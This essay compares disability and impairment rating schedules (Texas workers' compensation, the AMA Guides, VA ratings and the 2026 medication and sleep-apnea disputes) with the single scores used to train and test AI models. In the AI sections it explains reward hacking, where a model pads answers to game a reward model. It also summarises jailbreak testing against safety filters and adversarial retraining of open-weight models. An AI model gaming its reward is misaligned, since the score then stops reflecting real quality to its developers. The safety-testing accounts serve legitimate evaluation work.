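# What disputes over impairment rating schedules show about reducing different harms to one number

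## How an injury becomes a percentage and how a score trains an AI model

An impairment rating schedule is an official set of tables and rules that turns medical findings into a percentage. Workers' compensation systems, which pay employees hurt at work regardless of fault, use these schedules to set payments for harm that will not heal. Veterans' programs and some motor accident schemes use them too. A single schedule may cover amputated fingers, stiff spines, scarred lungs and depression on one scale, usually whole person impairment (WPI), which runs from 0 to 100%.

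Developers of AI models face a similar task. A language model's answers can be wrong, rude or dangerous, which are quite different faults, but developers turn judgments of those answers into one score and train the model to raise it. American legislatures began writing schedules in 1912, so workers, insurers, doctors and courts have had more than a century to dispute the ratings, while developers have trained language models on such scores for less than a decade.

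### One back injury in Texas

A rating is easy to follow from start to finish in Texas because the state's payment rule is simple arithmetic. One practice case in the Texas Department of Insurance's *Designated Doctor Certification Course*, for doctors who examine workers in disputed claims, concerns a 28-year-old warehouse worker who lifted a 50-pound box and felt pain in the lower back and right leg. A physician diagnosed a lumbar sprain, prescribed painkillers and a muscle relaxant, and cleared the worker to return to work with a 20-pound lifting limit, which the employer could accommodate. The worker then saw a physical therapist six times.

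A Texas worker who earns less during recovery because of the injury draws temporary benefits, usually 70% of the gap between the old wage and present earnings. These stop at maximum medical improvement, which the Texas Legislature's *Labor Code* defines as the date after which nobody can reasonably expect further material recovery, or the end of 104 weeks of benefits, whichever comes first. A worker with recent or approved spinal surgery can get an extension. The 104-week limit is a legal cutoff that doesn't depend on a medical finding, so a worker without an extension who is still improving at week 105 gets a permanent rating anyway. As a medical concept, maximum medical improvement has no standard time limit, according to LexisNexis' *State-by-State Use of AMA Guides* (2019), because healing depends on the diagnosis and the person.

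The doctor then examines the employee and must identify objective findings of permanent impairment, document and analyze them, compare them with the criteria in the tables, and assign one percentage for the whole body. *Certification of Maximum Medical Improvement and Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*, a 2026 draft rule from the Texas Department of Insurance, lists these steps. Under the Texas Legislature's definition, a finding is objective only if another doctor can confirm it "without reliance on the subjective symptoms perceived by the employee", so pain alone does not count toward the percentage.

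The tables come from the American Medical Association's *Guides to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* (the AMA Guides). Texas doctors still use the fourth edition, from 1993, though the Texas Department of Insurance plans to move to the sixth. For the spine, the fourth edition sorts injuries into numbered categories, each with a fixed percentage. A lower back that hurts but shows no clinical signs falls in category I and rates 0%. Signs such as muscle guarding, without proof of nerve damage, put it in category II, at 5%. Category III, at 10%, requires evidence of a damaged nerve root, such as a lost reflex or a wasted muscle. According to the department's training slides, most spine impairments fall in the two lowest categories and some reach the third. A worker with a strained back can therefore realistically expect only 0%, 5% or 10%.

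Suppose the doctor finds muscle guarding and no nerve damage, and so assigns 5%. (Had the worker also hurt a shoulder, the doctor would have merged the two ratings into one by a formula.) The payment rule is in a later chapter of the Texas Legislature's *Labor Code*: three weeks of benefits for each percentage point, at 70% of the worker's average weekly wage, up to a cap. A rating of 5% therefore pays 15 weeks. With the rating R in percentage points and W the average weekly wage, the total is

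3 × R × 0.7 × W = 2.1 × R × W.

The Texas Department of Insurance's *Workers' compensation income and medical benefits* uses a sample wage of $906.23 a week. At that wage, the benefit is about $634 a week, and a 5% rating is worth about $9,500 in total. A 10% rating is worth twice that total. A worker who earned half the wage would receive half as much for the same back injury.

Once the impairment benefits run out, a worker rated at 15% or more may qualify for supplemental benefits. The worker must also be out of work, or earning less than 80% of the old wage, as a direct result of the impairment, must be looking for a job or retraining, and must not have taken the impairment benefits as a lump sum. For someone with the sample wage and no earnings, the supplement is about $580 a week, which a worker rated at 14% cannot get however long the unemployment lasts.

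Either side can contest the rating, normally within 90 days of written notice. The state then sends the worker to a designated doctor, whose report is presumed correct unless the other medical evidence outweighs it. If it does, officials must adopt one of the other doctors' ratings and cannot choose a figure in between. The Texas Department of Insurance estimates that hearing officers adopt the designated doctor's report in about 80% of disputes that involve only the rating and the date of maximum medical improvement.

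The parties can argue over a narrow question. In one appeal at the Texas Workers' Compensation Commission, which formerly ran the system, the worker wanted the designated doctor's rating of 15%, and the employer defended the hearing officer's 10%. They disagreed about whether the fourth edition lets a doctor rate a spine between two categories, and could have done so even if they agreed on the spine's condition. The five-point difference was worth 15 more weeks of pay and a chance at the supplement.

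### Impairment and disability

The percentage in this example measures impairment, which is the loss, or loss of use, of a body part, organ system or mental function. Disability is the effect of an impairment on a person's ability to work or live as before. A bookkeeper and a warehouse worker with the same back injury have the same impairment, but the bookkeeper may miss a week of work while the warehouse worker may have to leave the occupation.

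Texas law separates impairment from disability, which it defines as the inability, because of the injury, to get and keep work at the pre-injury wage. The Texas Department of Insurance warns workers that "disability" here does not refer to a physical handicap. Impairment benefits do not depend on disability in this sense, so a bookkeeper who returns at full pay collects them for the same number of weeks as a warehouse worker with the same impairment rating who does not return.

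A high impairment rating often does not lead to a continuing claim for lost wages. *Income Benefits in the Texas Workers' Compensation System* (Garza, 2025) reports that among workers injured in 2015, 42,506 claims received a rating and 2,456 of those (5.8%) reached the 15% required for supplemental benefits. Those benefits also require lost earnings, and only 249 claims drew them, so roughly nine in ten claims with a high enough rating never did. The gap is not a reliable count of how many workers were back at work, because some will have failed the job-search rule or taken a lump sum.

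In principle, different people also make the two judgments. According to LexisNexis, physicians rate the impairment, and administrators, who can consider the person's job and circumstances, decide on the disability. The American Medical Association's *AMA Guides® to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment* likewise assigns compensation to state governments and describes the rating as often "only one input" into a complex calculation. In Texas, however, the legislature simply multiplies the doctor's figure by three, so the length of the benefit depends mainly on the doctor's table, whatever the physicians who wrote it intended.

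Officials also blur the terms. Luintel and Hinojosa (2026), in a state study of Texas ratings, describe the rating as a medical data point that conveys "the severity of disability". They also quote the AMA's definition of a rating as a "consensus-derived percentage estimate of loss of activity". Consensus is needed because no instrument can measure the percentage directly. A panel of experts agreed, for example, that a back in a certain condition should count as 5%, and every later doctor who finds the same signs applies that figure.

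### Four schedules

Four schedules have produced much of the argument over such numbers.

The AMA Guides began as a 1958 journal article on the limbs and back and became a book in 1971. The American Medical Association says more than 40 states rely on them, though not all use the same edition. LexisNexis found that almost 20 states had developed some form of their own rating system, but the two counts can overlap because some of those states refer doctors to the AMA Guides for injuries their own tables don't cover. The sixth edition, first published in 2008, works differently from the one Texas uses. The doctor uses the diagnosis to place the patient in one of five classes, each with a range of percentages, then adjusts the rating within that range based on the patient's history, examination and test results. *Spinal Impairment Case Examples* (Hazlewood, Talmage and Eskay-Auerbach, 2014)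 describes patients with persistent, documented back pain but no objective findings, who can receive 1 to 3% under the sixth edition, depending on how well they function.

California starts with the whole person impairment (WPI) percentage from the fifth edition of the AMA Guides. For injuries since 2013, raters multiply the WPI by 1.4 and then adjust the result for the worker's occupation and age. The result is a permanent disability rating, which can differ between a bookkeeper and a warehouse worker with the same back injury.

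The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has its own schedule for conditions connected with military service. Its ratings go from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, and each step corresponds to a monthly payment. Congress directed the VA to base the ratings, as far as practicable, on the average loss of earning capacity in civilian occupations. Because the ratings are based on an average, a veteran who earns well despite a 50% rating keeps the 50% payment.

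New South Wales (NSW), in Australia, issues guidelines for workers' compensation that adopt most of the AMA's fifth edition and replace parts of it. For psychiatric injury, doctors use a local scale to grade impairment in areas of life such as self-care, travel and concentration, then convert the grades to WPI. The percentage determines several entitlements, including whether a worker can claim a lump sum.

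### Why legislatures wanted a number

Before compensation statutes, an injured American worker had to sue the employer for negligence. Employers had strong defenses. They could argue that a fellow worker had caused the accident, that the employee had accepted the risk, or that the employee had been careless too. Suits were slow and costly and often left families with nothing. In 1911 states began to pass laws under which the employer pays limited compensation regardless of fault and the worker gives up the right to sue. By 1949 every state had such a law.

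O'Keefe recounts in *The Guides To The Evaluation of Permanent Impairment and Workers' Compensation* that the earliest of these laws had no schedules. They paid for actual wage loss, week by week, by comparing earnings before and after the injury. This measure is hard to administer, even if it sounds like the fairest. Someone has to track the worker's pay for years and separate the effect of the injury from inflation, motivation and deliberate underemployment. It also gives nothing to a worker who returns at full pay but struggles outside work.

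The first schedules listed body parts and assigned each a number of weeks of benefits. Their defenders argued that a loss as serious as a hand would eventually reduce anyone's earnings, so the law could presume the wage loss without requiring proof. They also argued that a missing hand is easy to see, so "awards could be made with no controversy whatever", a phrase O'Keefe takes from the legal scholar Arthur Larson.

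Both arguments were good when applied to hands. Legislatures then extended the schedules to smaller body parts, to partial loss of use, and eventually to the back, the internal organs and the body as a whole. The second argument no longer holds for many of these injuries, because doctors who would agree that a hand is gone may well disagree about whether a back shows muscle guarding. The presumption of wage loss is also weaker, since a slightly stiff finger costs many people no earnings. Meanwhile, systems began to pay scheduled benefits as lump sums, and workers came to see the money as the price of the lost part, although the drafters had meant it as an advance on lost wages. O'Keefe reports that in Indiana in the early 1990s, only 2.5% of cases involved permanent impairment, but they accounted for more than half of the system's total cost.

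After these changes there was still a case for using a number, though a different one. In 1972, a national commission on workers' compensation reported its concern that awards for permanent injury varied so much from state to state, and called for more consistent use of guidelines such as the first AMA Guides. If every doctor follows the same method, similar injuries get similar ratings, which leaves administrators less to decide and lawyers less to dispute. Insurers can estimate what a claim will cost. The worker in the Texas example can learn the benefit amount within days of the examination and collect it without a trial. Any alternative to the single number has to match those advantages or justify giving them up.

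### From judgments to a score in AI training

AI developers had a different reason to want a number. Their training algorithms need one. A language model produces text by assigning probabilities to possible next words. To improve the model's answers through trial and feedback, the algorithm needs a signal of which ones are better. It needs this for many thousands of answers, far more than people could grade one at a time.

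The standard method starts by having the model write two answers to the same request. A person, or another AI model with written instructions, then picks the better one. One answer may be accurate but curt, while the other is friendly but slightly wrong. The judge somehow weighs these faults against each other, and the developers record the choice, usually without the reasons for it.

From many such choices developers train a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. In the most common version, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their two scores:

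P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores imply an even chance that judges would pick A, and a one-point lead for A implies that they would pick it about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Because the formula uses only differences between scores, the scores have no natural zero and no ceiling, unlike a percentage of a whole person.

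The reward model then replaces the judges. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the language model's probabilities so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers repeat this over many answers. They commonly subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model is least reliable on text unlike the text its judges saw. For programming and mathematics, they often replace the reward model with an automatic check that also produces a number, such as whether the code passes a set of tests.

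A harm score is a number representing how harmful an output is. Developers may get it from a classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labeled as harmful or harmless, or from an AI grader with a written scale. In training, they can subtract it from the reward. In a running product, they can block any answer that scores above a set level, and in testing, they can compare the average scores of two models. The number's meaning varies. Many classifiers return the estimated probability that a text belongs to a forbidden category, rather than how much damage the text could do, so an obvious insult and a set of instructions for a weapon might both score 0.95.

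Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the score instead of doing what it was meant to measure. Suppose judges tend to prefer longer answers because length looks like thoroughness. The reward model learns this preference and scores longer answers higher. Training then makes the language model's answers longer, first with useful detail and later with repetition and filler. The score keeps rising after the answers stop improving. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the training algorithm strengthens whatever earned a higher score.

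Ratings and rewards both raise the questions of what is lost when different harms become one number and what happens when someone gains from changing that number. A reader can't tell from a 5% rating alone whether the injury was to the back or to another part of the body, or from a reward of 2.3 whether the answer was slightly rude or slightly false. At the sample Texas wage, each percentage point is worth about $1,900, so the worker gains from a higher rating and the insurer from a lower one. In AI training, the pressure comes from the procedure itself, which adjusts the model at every step to raise its score.

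## Deciding what the number should measure

Experts who agree to rate a stiff back at 5% still have to decide what it is 5% of. Compensation systems have mostly chosen among four quantities. Anatomical loss is the part of the body that is missing or no longer works. Limits on daily activities are difficulties that prevent the person from doing ordinary tasks, such as dressing or climbing stairs. Lost earning capacity is the fall in what the person could earn. Lost quality of life includes pain, lost pleasures and anything else that makes life worse, whether or not it costs money.

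The choice of what to measure changes who counts as worse off. Suppose a concert pianist and a schoolteacher each lose the little finger of the left hand. The losses are anatomically identical and affect daily life similarly, since both people have a slightly weaker grip but can still dress, cook and drive. The pianist loses more income, giving up performing for a conservatory post at 60% of the old pay, while the teacher is back in the classroom within a month at full pay. But the teacher loses more quality of life if the pianist had come to dread touring and is happier in the new job, while the teacher had played the cello every evening for thirty years and has had to stop.

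Earning capacity can also mean either the person's own capacity or an average. Under the VA's average, the pianist and the teacher would again get the same rating, while California's adjustment for occupation would rate the pianist higher.

Each possible measure has drawbacks. Anatomical loss is easy to verify but shows little about how the loss affected the person. Earnings suit a system meant to replace wages, but they leave out retired people. Quality of life is the broadest measure and the hardest to verify, and someone who adapts well, as the pianist did, receives less under it. Some systems avoid part of the choice by making separate awards for separate losses.

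A law often names one quantity but has doctors measure another. The VA's statute names earning capacity, while its regulations base ratings on the ability to function in daily life, including employment. For a bad back, the examiner mostly measures how many degrees it bends. Researchers have tested whether degrees of bending track earnings by comparing ratings with pay. As long as earning capacity, daily functioning and range of motion change together, officials don't need to say which one a rating represents, but medication can affect the three differently.

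### The VA dispute over medication

A veteran's back might bend forward 50 degrees after an anti-inflammatory pill and 25 degrees without it. The VA's spine table gives a 20% rating to a back that bends more than 30 degrees but no more than 60, and 40% to one that bends 30 degrees or less. The veteran's rating doubles if the examiner rates the back as it would be without the pill.

The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Evaluative Rating* (2026) traces the legal argument to *Jones v. Shinseki*, a 2012 decision of the Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The schedule is a list of numbered diagnostic codes, only a few of which mention medication. The court treated the omission as deliberate. If a code did not mention medication, the VA's appeals board could not deny a higher rating on the ground that medication had helped. The code in *McCarroll v. McDonald* (2016) did mention medication, so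 the rule did not apply, but the court restated it more strongly, as a duty to "discount" the benefit of the drugs. The VA objects that *Jones* had not used that word about ratings. It reads *Jones* as only barring the board from adding a criterion to a code, whereas discounting requires someone to estimate how the veteran would be without treatment.

In *Ingram v. Collins*, decided on March 12, 2025, the court applied the duty to musculoskeletal conditions. Carlton Ingram, an Army veteran, wanted higher ratings for his back and ankles under codes that depend on range of motion. According to the National Veterans Legal Services Program (NVLSP, 2026), which represented him, the VA examiner had not assessed how severe his condition was without medication. The VA argued that its musculoskeletal criteria already allowed for the worst case, so no discount was needed. The court disagreed and held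 that the board must discount the benefit of medication, and that the VA must obtain evidence of the condition's "baseline severity" if the file does not contain it.

The VA appealed, and on February 17, 2026, while the appeal was pending, it published a rule requiring the opposite. Examiners were not to estimate or discount the effects of medication or treatment, whether or not a code mentioned them. If treatment lowered the level of disability, then under the rule "the rating will be based on that lowered disability level". The rule took effect at once, without the usual public comment period beforehand. The agency justified the hurry by saying that the decision under appeal could apply to more than 500 diagnostic codes and force it to decide over 350,000 pending claims again. It would also have had to retrain its examiners and adjudicators.

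On the merits, the VA argued that compensation should follow the impairment a veteran lives with. If a drug restores some of the ability to work, it restores some earning capacity, and a payment for the untreated condition covers a loss the veteran does not have. The untreated condition is also harder to assess, because an examiner can measure a veteran's back as it is but has to guess how it would be without the drug. One judge in *McCarroll* had already warned, in a separate opinion, that the court's approach "invites medical speculation".

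The earnings argument is weaker than it looks, because the statute refers to average losses. An average of veterans with bad backs would include many who take something for the pain, but that doesn't mean one veteran's rating should drop when that veteran's pills work. The worry about speculation is more serious, though how serious depends on the condition. A patient who skips a painkiller for a day can describe the result, and old records may show how the back was before treatment. For someone who has taken a psychiatric drug for twenty years, there may be no useful record.

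Opponents made several objections that are easy to confuse. The day after publication, the Veterans of Foreign Wars (VFW) argued that medication can make a condition tolerable and create an illusion of real improvement. It also asked how the VA would account for side effects and conditions that fluctuate. These objections are about inaccurate measurement, so an agency could accept them and still rate the treated condition. Its examiners would need to record drowsiness from the drug, and bad days as well as good ones.

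The objection to penalizing treatment is harder for the VA to accommodate. In a February 24 letter (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal and other lawmakers argued that the rule made veterans choose between following a prescribed treatment and keeping their benefits. Better examinations can't remove that conflict, because veterans lose more money by improving when examiners record the improvement more accurately.

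The lawmakers quoted one of more than 18,000 comments opposing the rule, from a serving soldier whose disabled wife cannot survive without medication. As the soldier saw, she has no choice about taking it, so she is a poor example of the incentive to skip treatment. Her case instead supports the claim that the country owes her for the injury it caused, even if a treatment she can never stop is successful. Someone who holds this view wants the rating to measure the injury itself, while the VA wanted it to measure what remains after treatment. The two sides could therefore have agreed on every medical fact and still reached different percentages.

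The lawmakers put the rule's estimated savings at $23 billion. The VA soon announced that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it on February 27, ten days after publication. The Department of Veterans Affairs' *Rescission of Interim Final Rule, Evaluative Rating* (2026) restored the old wording, explained that many commenters had read the rule as a threat to benefits, and left the legal questions to the courts. The government continued its appeal for another month and then dropped it. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit dismissed the case on March 30, 2026, so *Ingram* stands.

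The decision settles less than either side's rhetoric suggests. The court interpreted the schedule as the VA had written it and did not decide what a disability rating ought to measure. It had accepted since *Jones* that the VA could change the result by rewriting the schedule.

### Sleep apnea and tinnitus

Congress has since taken up the same question for two common conditions. People with sleep apnea repeatedly stop breathing in their sleep, and many use a CPAP machine, which holds the airway open with pressurized air. The television station WMAR reports that the current schedule gives 50% to a veteran who needs the machine and 30% to one with persistent daytime sleepiness. The schedule uses the treatment as evidence of severity regardless of how well it works, so a veteran who sleeps soundly with a CPAP can have a higher rating than one who is exhausted every day but has not been prescribed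 one.

The Take Care of America's Veterans Act, as it came before the House of Representatives in July (Congressional Record, 2026), would reverse this. Sleep apnea without symptoms would rate 0%, "with or without treatment", and apnea that treatment only partly relieved would rate 10%. A veteran would get 50% only if treatment did not work or another medical condition prevented its use, and 100% only if the apnea had also damaged an organ.

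The bill would do by statute, for one disease, what the February rule tried to do for the whole schedule. It is compatible with *Ingram* because the court's rule does not apply where the rating criteria themselves account for treatment. Its drafters also anticipated part of the incentive problem, so a veteran who could use the machine but doesn't would not qualify for 50%. The rating that veteran would get is less clear, because someone who has symptoms and refuses treatment does not clearly fit any of the four grades.

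Supporters present the change as a medical update. According to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs' *The Take Care of America's Veterans Act* (2026), the change draws on revisions the VA proposed in 2022 to reflect advances in treatment, and the savings would pay for the rest of the package, including more generous retirement pay for some combat-injured veterans. Nieberg (2026), in *Vets groups slam House for quietly passing divisive benefits bill*, cites a VA estimate that the 2022 proposal could cut compensation by $57 billion over ten years. The medical case may well be sound, but the sponsors also needed the money, and the two reasons are hard to separate.

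Opponents repeated the argument from the medication dispute. A June letter from Senator Kelly's office (2026) cites Disabled American Veterans, a membership organization, for the view that effective medication does not remove a condition's effect on earning potential. This argument is better than the appeal to incentives in one respect, because it uses the quantity named in the statute and leaves only the facts in dispute. Settling them would require earnings data on treated veterans.

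Tinnitus, a ringing or other sound with no outside source, usually gets a 10% rating on its own under the current schedule. The July text would treat it as a symptom of another condition and end separate payment unless the veteran also has service-connected hearing loss too mild to rate above 0%. Of three veterans with the same ringing, one with slight hearing loss would get 10% for the tinnitus, while one whose hearing loss already rates 10% and one with normal hearing would get nothing for it. That is defensible if a rating measures disease, because the ringing and the deafness may come from the same damaged ear. But if a rating measures what the person lives with, the ringing is an additional harm for all three.

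The House passed the bill by voice vote on November 11, 2026. Senator Jerry Moran, the Republican chairman of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, then offered a substitute text. His office described it as preserving the standalone rating for tinnitus, in a release reprinted in the Salina Post's *Moran introduces improvements to the Take Care of America's Veterans Act* (2026). That is true in a narrow sense, but the standalone rating would generally be 0%, as Blake (2026) explains in *VA update*. With a 0% rating, the VA would recognize the harm but pay nothing for it each month. The rating could still help a veteran qualify for VA health care, or claim for a further condition, such as migraine, that the tinnitus had caused.

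Moran kept the sleep apnea scale, which would apply to claims filed on or after January 1, 2027. Compensation already in effect would be protected. Michael Ryan, a finance commentator whom Blake interviewed, pointed out that two veterans with essentially the same condition could receive very different benefits because one had filed earlier.

The Senate had not voted by November 25. Nieberg reports that the package needs 60 votes there and that a Senate aide expected it to fail. If the Senate passes Moran's version, the House must agree to it before the new Congress arrives in January, when unfinished bills lapse. Blumenthal, who will chair the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs from January, condemned the House bill in the committee's *Blumenthal Statement on House Republicans' Secretive Effort to Cut Veterans Benefits* (2026). One possible way around these obstacles is to insert the measure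 into a must-pass bill. On December 4 the commander of Disabled American Veterans was still campaigning against this. Donovan (2026), in *Congress*, objected that it would let lawmakers escape accountability for the measure.

### What an AI harm score measures

Developers who score the harmfulness of an AI model's answers face a similar choice. They can ask whether an answer breaks a written rule, how much damage it is likely to cause, or how much it adds to what a wrongdoer could already do.

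Three answers from a model can each be the worst on a different measure. In the first, the model writes a joke full of slurs at the user's request, and nobody else reads it. This is the clearest breach of a typical content policy, though it may do little damage. In the second, the model tells an anonymous user the dangerous dose of a common painkiller. This adds almost nothing to public knowledge, but it could be fatal if the user is suicidal. In the third, the model explains why a bacterial culture keeps dying. This advice may break no rule and will nearly always go to a student or a technician, but it could give the rare user who is trying to make a weapon the missing step.

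Rule violation is the easiest to score, for the same reason that a missing finger is easy to rate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes filters that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built from a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model generated examples of each kind, and the filters learned to tell them apart. People can check such a filter against the list, but its score still depends on what the people who wrote the list thought mattered.

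OpenAI has moved partly from rules toward consequences. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah, Brakman and colleagues (2025) criticize training that teaches a model either to comply or to refuse according to how harmful the request looks. Their method instead scores the answer and penalizes violations of OpenAI's policies, with larger penalties for more serious ones. A model can then be rewarded for answering a question about fireworks in general terms without giving a recipe. The policy still defines what counts as a violation, so the score is rule-based with some allowance for severity.

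Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its models, goes further. The January 2026 version asks the model to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm would be, and how many people it would affect. It also asks how much difference the model's help would make, given, for instance, that the information may be freely available. It suggests imagining that a thousand different users had sent the same message and choosing the best response to them all. For the laboratory question, that means weighing the benefit to hundreds of students against a small chance of helping one attacker. Anthropic uses the document in training, including to have Claude rank possible answers. Likely consequences and added help both affect such a ranking, but it does not show how much each contributed.

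For the most dangerous subjects, developers treat added help as a separate category, often called "uplift". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets its "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk at meaningful assistance that would enable novices to create known threats. The comparison is with what novices could do using tools available in 2021. If the comparison group could instead use last year's AI models, each new model might add only a little, and developers could keep finding small increases while the total danger grew.

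Anthropic tried to measure uplift directly before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. According to the model's system card, the company's published account of its tests, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged about 25%, and those who also had the model averaged about 63%. The uplift was the ratio of these scores, about 2.5. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out the level of risk that called for stronger protections, and it applied them. Even this trial measured a proxy, because a written plan still has to be turned into a working weapon.

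Developers can't run a two-day trial with volunteers on each of the many thousands of answers a model produces in training. They therefore tend to measure uplift occasionally, for the model as a whole, and to train and filter on something easier to measure, such as compliance with a rule. Similarly, the VA's disability ratings are meant by law to reflect lost earnings, but its examiners measure how far joints bend.

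### Scoring a model with or without its safeguards

The medication dispute has a close counterpart in AI testing. Most public models run behind safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block what the training misses. A tester can score the protected system that users interact with or the model underneath. Sharma and colleagues did both by sending a Claude model 10,000 machine-written attempts at evading its safety training, with and without new filters. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them, and both figures are accurate scores of the same underlying model.

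The argument for testing a model with its safeguards resembles the VA's. Users deal with the model as protected, so a score for the model without safeguards measures a danger that most of them will never meet. But attackers find ways around filters, and a thief who copied the model could run it without any. Anthropic therefore gave the participants in its weapons-planning trial a version with the safeguards removed.

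The case for removing a model's refusals before testing it is strongest when the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then retrain it to stop refusing. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues trained the larger one to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold. Testing the model as released, with its refusals intact, would have shown little about the risk from such retraining.

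When an impairment rating counts the benefit of treatment, a veteran whose score falls after treatment loses money. Counting the benefit of safeguards in a model's harm score has the opposite effect, because the developer gains from a lower score and so has a reason to build them. If regulators scored only the model without its safeguards, a careful company and a careless one could receive the same score. But the underlying model could become far more dangerous with no change in its score if they looked only at the protected product.

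Developers can report both figures, and OpenAI's framework provides for separate reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Running the same test twice is inexpensive, but a VA examiner can't safely take a veteran off medication to get the second figure, and the VA's payment table uses only one rating.

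## Placing unlike harms on one scale

After officials agree on what a rating should measure, they still have to decide how much each condition counts. A schedule needs one figure for a lost thumb and another for scarred lungs. Because payments depend on these figures, the ratio between them matters as much as either one, and no doctor can find that ratio by examining a patient.

### Where the percentages came from

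Most states have kept a version of their early lists, which assign weeks of pay to body parts. In *Written Statement of Emily A. Spieler, J.D*, Spieler (2010) told Congress that 43 jurisdictions still used such a list for injuries like the loss of a limb. She was then a law school dean and had earlier run West Virginia's workers' compensation program.

Veterans' disability ratings have been officially tied to earnings for over a century. In the War Risk Insurance Act of 1917, Congress stopped setting disabled veterans' compensation by rank and called for a schedule based on the average loss of earning capacity from each injury. It used an average so as not to penalize a veteran who overcame a handicap and went back to work, according to an official history in the National Academies' *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008). According to *Honoring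 the Call to Duty*, a review of veterans' benefits, the government issued a provisional table in 1919 and the first official schedule in 1921, then revised the schedule comprehensively in 1925, 1933 and 1945. The U.S. Code's *Authority for schedule for rating disabilities* (2023) still uses the phrase "average impairments of earning capacity".

Researchers can measure average lost earnings, at least in principle. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted that since 1945 people had repeatedly questioned what the ratings were based on and whether they reflected veterans' current losses.

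The American Medical Association's percentages had no such link. Its Committee on Medical Rating of Physical Impairment produced the first set for the 1958 article *A Guide to the Evaluation of Permanent Impairment*. According to LexisNexis, the article was well received, and the association went on to cover other organ systems in the same way, producing 13 guides in all. The 1971 book put their percentages side by side.

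By then, the association and the state legislatures had both assigned values to the same limbs. Spieler found "striking" differences between the two sets, particularly in the value of an arm relative to a leg. The association's 1971 percentages did not correlate with the awards already in the statutes. A legislature that wants to replace wages has reason to value an arm differently from a doctor who is thinking about walking and dressing, so neither set of figures is obviously wrong.

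### The missing evidence

Spieler served on a seven-member committee that the association appointed to advise on the fifth edition. The committee broke up before the edition was complete, and five former members published their criticisms in the association's journal. *Recommendations to guide revision of the Guides* (2000) criticizes the book for lacking a "comprehensive, valid, reliable, unbiased, and evidence-based system" for rating impairments. The five wanted the association to improve the validity and internal consistency of the ratings, document whether doctors could reproduce them, and keep the book as a tool for rating impairment rather than disability.

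Ten years later, Spieler told Congress that the central problem remained. By the sixth edition's own account, its percentages rested on "normative judgments that are not data driven". Fifty-three specialists contributed, but the book did not describe how they arrived at new numbers. It gave the body parts the same relative importance as in 1971, despite decades of research on how injured workers fare.

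Spieler complained that nobody had checked the percentages against an outcome such as lost earnings, and that outsiders could not see how the group had reached agreement. A better procedure can solve the second problem without solving the first.

The American Medical Association responded mainly by changing its procedures. In 2019 it set up a permanent editorial panel, which has ranked the kinds of support it accepts for a change to the *Guides*. According to the association's *AMA Guides® proposal submissions*, the panel puts published research first, then data from routine medical practice, then other peer-reviewed sources such as specialists' guidelines. Structured consensus comes last, as a substitute when there isn't enough evidence. To reach consensus, the panel prefers the Delphi method, in which experts give their estimates separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and then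 revise their own.

The panel used a version of this method to revise the chapters on the limbs, spine and pelvis. Melhorn, Gelinas, Martin and colleagues (2025) then compared the 2008 and 2024 rules in *Comparative Analysis of Spine and Pelvis Impairment Rating Using the AMA Guides*. Two physicians from the panel rated 19 written cases under both. Twelve cases kept the same rating, and the average ratings were nearly identical, at 9.79% and 10.11%. Melhorn and Martin, who co-chair the panel, and their coauthors consider this a success because courts and insurers can change editions without disruption. But the result doesn't answer Spieler, because if the 2008 percentages were judgments without data, a revision that reproduces them has the same weakness.

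More clinical research would help only partly. A good study can show that a diagnosis is sound or that two doctors will agree on it, but not that a fused spine impairs a person by 15% rather than 25%, or that it is worse than losing a kidney. Somebody has to make those comparisons and keep them consistent with all the others in the schedule.

### When a ranking fits on one scale

Mathematicians can state exactly what consistency requires. Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as bad as B". A harm score h represents a person's judgments if

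h(A) ≥ h(B) exactly when A ≽ B.

A person can rank the harms in a finite table from mildest to worst, with ties where needed, and number them if their judgments are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two harms, the person judges at least one to be at least as bad as the other. Transitivity means that if they judge A at least as bad as B, and B at least as bad as C, they also judge A at least as bad as C.

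Transitivity rules out cycles. A worker might consider deafness worse than a stiff wrist because it is isolating, a stiff wrist worse than a facial scar because it interferes with work, and a facial scar worse than deafness because strangers stare. No three numbers can represent these judgments, because the first would have to be larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger than the first. A panel of experts can produce such a cycle by majority vote even if each member's own rankings are consistent.

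When harms vary by degree, there is a third requirement, continuity. If A is worse than B, then any harm close enough to A must also be worse than B. This rules out giving one kind of harm strict priority over another. Suppose any increase in the risk of death is worse than any amount of pain. Then even a one-in-a-billion risk without pain is worse than agony without risk. But if that tiny risk falls to zero, agony is the worse harm, which violates continuity.

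No real-valued scale can represent that priority. At each level of risk, agony is worse than no pain, so there must be a gap between their scores. Gaps for different risks can't overlap, because the higher risk must always score worse. Every gap contains at least one fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers, and no two gaps share one. But there are more possible levels of risk than fractions, so not every level can have a gap.

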